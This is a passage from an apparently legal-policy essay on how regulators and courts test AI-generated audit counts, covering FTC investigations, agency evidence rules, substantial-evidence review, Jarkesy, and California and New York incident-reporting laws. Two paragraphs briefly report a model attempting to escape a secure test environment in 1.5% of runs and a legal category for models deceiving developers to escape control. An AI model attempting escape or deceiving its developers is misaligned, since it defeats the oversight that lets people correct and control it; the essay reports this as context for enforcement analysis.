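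Judge Charles Breyer has moved the hearing from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. The two parts of the expert's opinion may deserve different treatment. An ordinary program can check whether the model reproduced passages from a book by comparing the words. Whether the model imitated an author's style is a matter of judgment, so the expert would need to show that ChatGPT's answers agree with those of careful human readers.

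## Using a finding in regulatory enforcement

A regulator can rely on an AI-derived finding for months before any judge asks whether it is reliable. If the company settles, no judge may ever ask. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, investigates the chatbot company over its dosing policy, using the same million conversations and the same auditing model. The count of breaches would pass through some or all of these steps:

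| Step | Who checks the finding | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tip or incident report | FTC staff | Whether to look further |
| Demand for documents or testimony | A judge, but only if the company resists | Whether the material is relevant to a lawful investigation |
| Settlement talks | Each side's own experts | Whether settling is better than fighting |
| Complaint | The commissioners | Whether they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law |
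| FTC hearing | An administrative law judge, then the commissioners | Whether the evidence is reliable and what it proves |
| Appeal from the FTC | A federal appeals court | Whether substantial evidence supports the findings |
| Lawsuit in federal court | The trial judge | Whether the method satisfies Rule 702 |

### From a tip to a complaint

A regulator does not have to validate a tip before acting on it, so a false tip can lead to a formal complaint and years of litigation. The FTC's case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, began with a report from the security company Tiversa that a file on about 9,300 patients had spread to several internet addresses. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013. A former Tiversa employee later testified at the hearing that he had faked the evidence of the spread, but LabMD had already stopped testing samples in 2014. In 2015 the FTC's administrative law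 judge rejected that evidence and dismissed the case. The commissioners reversed the dismissal on other grounds, and a federal appeals court threw out their order in 2018 because it was too vague.

The FTC can demand records after a tip. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the investigation began in the summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives,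 and that Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the judge asks whether the agency has authority to investigate, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC could therefore base a demand on a count produced by AI, even one with a very high error rate. This is reasonable, because the records the FTC obtains may show that the count was wrong.

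The answers to such demands can also contain unreliable counts. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behavior. The total includes failed attempts, and some episodes come from tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehavior. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure testing environment in 1.5% of test runs. Over 200,000 runs, that rate would produce 3,000 attempts. But the model couldn't complete its task in those tests without escaping, so the FTC couldn't learn from either number how often the model misbehaves for customers.

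Before filing a complaint, FTC commissioners need "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a company can't challenge that judgment in court until the FTC's case is over. If the commissioners relied on an inaccurate count, the company has to defend itself in the FTC's case before it can raise the error in court.

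### Settling without a ruling on reliability

Under section 554(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets basic procedure for federal agencies, an agency must give parties a chance to offer settlements when circumstances permit, and holds a hearing only if they can't agree. The FTC normally takes public comments on a proposed settlement for 30 days, but no judge examines the evidence. Even when an agency settles in court, the judge examines little of it. In *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a judge may not refuse a settlement on the grounds that the agency hasn't proved its allegations.

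In 2025, the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the tool had been built to classify academic writing. FTC staff can evidently recognize a validation problem in a company's AI product, but because Workado settled, no judge tested the 53% figure.

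A settlement can also make later counts of violations more important. The FTC generally can't obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive practice, but it can when a company violates an FTC order, up to a maximum of more than $50,000 per violation. Suppose the chatbot company signs an order to follow its dosing policy, and the FTC later runs the auditing model on another million conversations with the same breach rate. If each breach is a violation, the raw count of 14,450 flags would put the maximum above $720 million, while the true count of 5,000 would put it at about $250 million. Courts usually impose far less than the maximum, but the company's lawyers will have the larger figure in mind when they negotiate.

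### Evidence in agency hearings

If the company doesn't settle, the FTC can hold its own hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern federal courts and don't generally bind agencies. Section 556(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as printed by the National Archives, lets an agency receive "any oral or documentary evidence", though it should exclude anything irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The agency may impose a sanction only if "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" supports it, so the judge can hear an unreliable count but can't base a sanction on it. The agency's lawyers must also prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

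The FTC's own rule, 16 CFR 3.43, is stricter about what evidence the judge may hear. It directs the judge to admit relevant, material and reliable evidence and to exclude unreliable evidence. It allows hearsay, including expert reports, if there are satisfactory signs of reliability. The company could use this rule to object to the dosing count, but unlike *Daubert*, the rule does not list factors to consider, such as testing or an error rate.

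Robertson (2013), a lawyer who helped draft the FTC's 2009 changes to its hearing rules, wrote that companies struggle to find past FTC decisions on evidence, while FTC staff usually keep a file of them. The FTC made those changes partly to speed up its hearings, according to its *Rules of Practice*. Under the changed rules, the hearing is normally set for eight months after the complaint. That is plenty of time to label 1,000 conversations unless the company first has to fight to get the prompt.

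Other agencies vary a good deal:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also exclude "unreliable" evidence from its hearings, under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Evidence*.
- The Federal Communications Commission's rule, in CustomsMobile's *Rules of evidence*, doesn't mention reliability.
- The Consumer Product Safety Commission applies the federal rules but lets its judges relax them (Chan Robles' *16 C.F.R. Subpart E*).
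- One Homeland Security rule, in eCFR's *Evidence*, lets the presiding officer borrow the federal rules to exclude unreliable evidence.
- A rule published by ATF, the federal firearms agency, borrows Rules 701 and 702 to decide whether an expert is qualified, which is no help against a qualified expert with an untested prompt.

### Review for substantial evidence

A company that loses before an agency can appeal to a federal court, but the court won't decide the facts afresh. It asks whether the agency had substantial evidence, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, which is a lower standard than a preponderance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but not to their findings of fact.

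The two main Supreme Court decisions concern disability benefits. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the agency relied on written reports by doctors who didn't testify. The Court held that the reports could be substantial evidence even though they were hearsay, partly because the claimant could have subpoenaed the doctors but didn't. A company that wants to attack a statistician's report should therefore insist on questioning the statistician at the hearing.

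*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) is closer to a dispute about an audit. An expert, relying partly on private surveys, testified that hundreds of thousands of suitable jobs existed for Michael Biestek, a former construction worker. Biestek's lawyer asked for the surveys and suggested removing the names, but the administrative law judge said the expert didn't have to produce them even redacted (Quimbee's *Biestek v. Berryhill*). The Supreme Court held, six to three, that an expert's refusal to provide data doesn't automatically prevent the testimony from being substantial evidence (SCOTUSblog's *Biestek v. Berryhill*). The Court said the inquiry is case by case, with deference to the judge who saw the hearing.

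By the same reasoning, an agency's count of dosing breaches might survive an appeal even if the company never saw the individual labels. But *Biestek* is a weaker precedent for the agency than it may appear, because the Court rejected only an automatic rule and Biestek hadn't asked it to decide whether the evidence in his own case was sufficient, as Ballotpedia's *Biestek v. Berryhill* shows. *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) also requires the reviewing court to consider evidence that detracts from the agency's finding, so if the company reran the audit and got 900 breaches, the court couldn't ignore that result.

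Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Daubert* applies in agency cases. In *Donahue v. Barnhart* (2002), the Seventh Circuit wrote that Rule 702 doesn't apply to disability hearings, but that experts must still use reliable methods because an agency needs substantial evidence. In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), an asylum case, it said that the "spirit" of *Daubert* applies to agencies, though it criticized the immigration judge for excluding a qualified expert. The Ninth Circuit refused to take this approach in *Bayliss v. Barnhart* (2005), holding that *Daubert* doesn't govern what evidence a Social Security judge may admit. *Biestek* rejected the Seventh Circuit's later rule that experts must produce their data on demand, but not its broader point that agencies need reliable evidence.

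### *Jarkesy* and the move to court

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) moved some penalty cases out of agency hearings. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud through its own hearing process. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury, because the SEC's claim resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the penalty was the kind of remedy that courts of law impose. The SEC must now seek such penalties in federal court, where Rule 702 applies to its experts.

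*Jarkesy* changes less for the FTC, which already needs a court to impose civil penalties. The FTC's in-house hearings lead to orders to stop a practice, and the decision doesn't require a jury for those. *Jarkesy* also doesn't bind the states, because the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury covers only federal cases. It is unclear how far the decision extends to new duties with no close equivalent in older law. If Congress let an agency fine companies for failing to report AI incidents, the agency could argue that it may hear those cases itself. That argument would be weaker for a claim that a company deceived people about its dosing policy, which looks much more like fraud.

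### Incident reporting in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and all three laws include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving the state power to verify what they say. Those implementing the law still have to decide how the state should sort through incident information.

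California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue, and a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A California court would hear the case and apply California's tests for expert evidence. No penalty case under SB 53 appears to be public yet. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

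Under deadlines like these, a company that monitors its models with another model has to decide when a flag becomes a discovery. It may send the state many false alarms if it reports every flag, but it may report a real emergency late if it waits until a person has read each one. A written rule would help, such as one requiring a person to read the most serious flags within a day. Without a rule, the attorney general could argue that the company discovered the incident when the model flagged it, and the company could reply that a flag with a 31% chance of being right is not a discovery.

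SB 53 also covers only a narrow range of incidents. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law left out the OpenAI hack in July. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit that behavior. Many of the episodes Mills describes would probably fall outside the law, so a low number of official reports would be poor evidence that models are behaving well.

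In November, California's government proposed expanding incident reporting and requiring independent testing throughout a model's development. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the governor has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Registration could make a finding more credible by reducing conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't provide an error rate or prevent an independent auditor from writing a bad prompt.

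### Guidance for agencies

In December 2024 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*. The recommendation advises agencies to assess a tool's risks, considering how its developers tested it and how much it depends on complete and accurate data. It also advises them to train staff to evaluate a tool's output before relying on it. When agencies notify a company of an action, the recommendation says they should disclose whether a tool provided "a meaningful basis" for it.

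The last of these would help the chatbot company most, because it can't ask for a prompt if it doesn't know that a language model did the reading. But the recommendation is only advice, and it doesn't include measuring an error rate for each use or giving the company the results. President Trump has also revoked one of the executive orders the recommendation builds on.

The Justice Department has been studying a different problem, fabricated evidence. According to the May 2026 minutes attached to Furman's report, the department had sent a pilot survey to administrative law judges and hoped for results in September. The survey asks what help the judges need, such as a rule or more training, and whether the technology used to make a fake matters to them. Many people appear before these judges without a lawyer. As an example of fabricated evidence, a department official cited fake medical reports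 in claims for disability or veterans' benefits. No results appear to be public, and they would be of limited use for audits, where the main dispute is over the labels rather than whether the logs are genuine.

### The dosing count before an agency and a court

Suppose the FTC could bring the dosing case in its own hearing or in federal court, and the company would object to the evidence in either one.

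| Evidence | FTC hearing | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| 14,450 flags from a model nobody tested | The judge should exclude it, but might admit it and give it little weight | The judge should exclude it |
| "About 5,000 breaches", corrected with a test on 1,000 harmless conversations | The judge would probably admit it and could discount it | The judge should exclude the figure unless the expert also gives its range, from zero to about 10,000 |
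| "At least about 3,850 breaches", from people reading 400 random flags | The judge would probably admit and accept it | The judge would probably admit it |
| 50 breaches that people have read | The judge would admit them, and they may be enough for an order to stop | The judge would admit them, but they would support only a small penalty |

The results differ most for the second kind of evidence. In court, the company could keep the jury from hearing the figure of 5,000, and if the trial judge wrongly admitted it, an appeals court could order a new trial, as in *EcoFactor*. In the agency case, the administrative law judge might write that the company breached its policy "thousands of times", and the commissioners might agree. An appeals court would ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached that conclusion. If the FTC had a qualified statistician on its side, the court might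 well uphold the finding, even though the test couldn't rule out zero.

This matters less if the FTC only wants an order to stop, because the company would have to follow its policy whether it had breached it 3,850 times or 5,000. A precise count matters mainly for penalties. The FTC has to go to court for those, so the stricter test tends to apply where errors in the count would cost the company most.

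### Whether agencies need a stricter rule

There are good reasons to let agencies hear evidence that a court would exclude. An agency hearing, like a trial without a jury, has no jurors to mislead, and the judge has to give reasons that the company can challenge on appeal. Many administrative law judges see the same kind of evidence repeatedly and learn its weaknesses. A strict rule would also do harm in benefits cases, where a sick person without a lawyer may have only a doctor's letter and no money for an expert.

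These arguments are weaker for an AI audit in an enforcement case. An administrative law judge may know consumer law well but never have seen a confusion matrix. The commissioners who approved the complaint also decide the case, and the appeals court defers to their findings. Depending on the agency's discovery rules, a company may also be less able to obtain the prompts and labels than it would be in a lawsuit. Agencies could reasonably keep a relaxed evidence rule for benefits cases but require proof of reliability, including a measured error rate, when they use an AI-derived count against a company.

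A stricter rule for hearings would not help a company that settles before one. It would probably help more if agencies had to hand over the definition, the prompt, the labels and the validation results when they first use a count in negotiations. An agency may have good reason to keep its methods secret early in an investigation, when a company could still delete or alter records. By the time it asks for a settlement, it should already have the logs, so that reason is much weaker.
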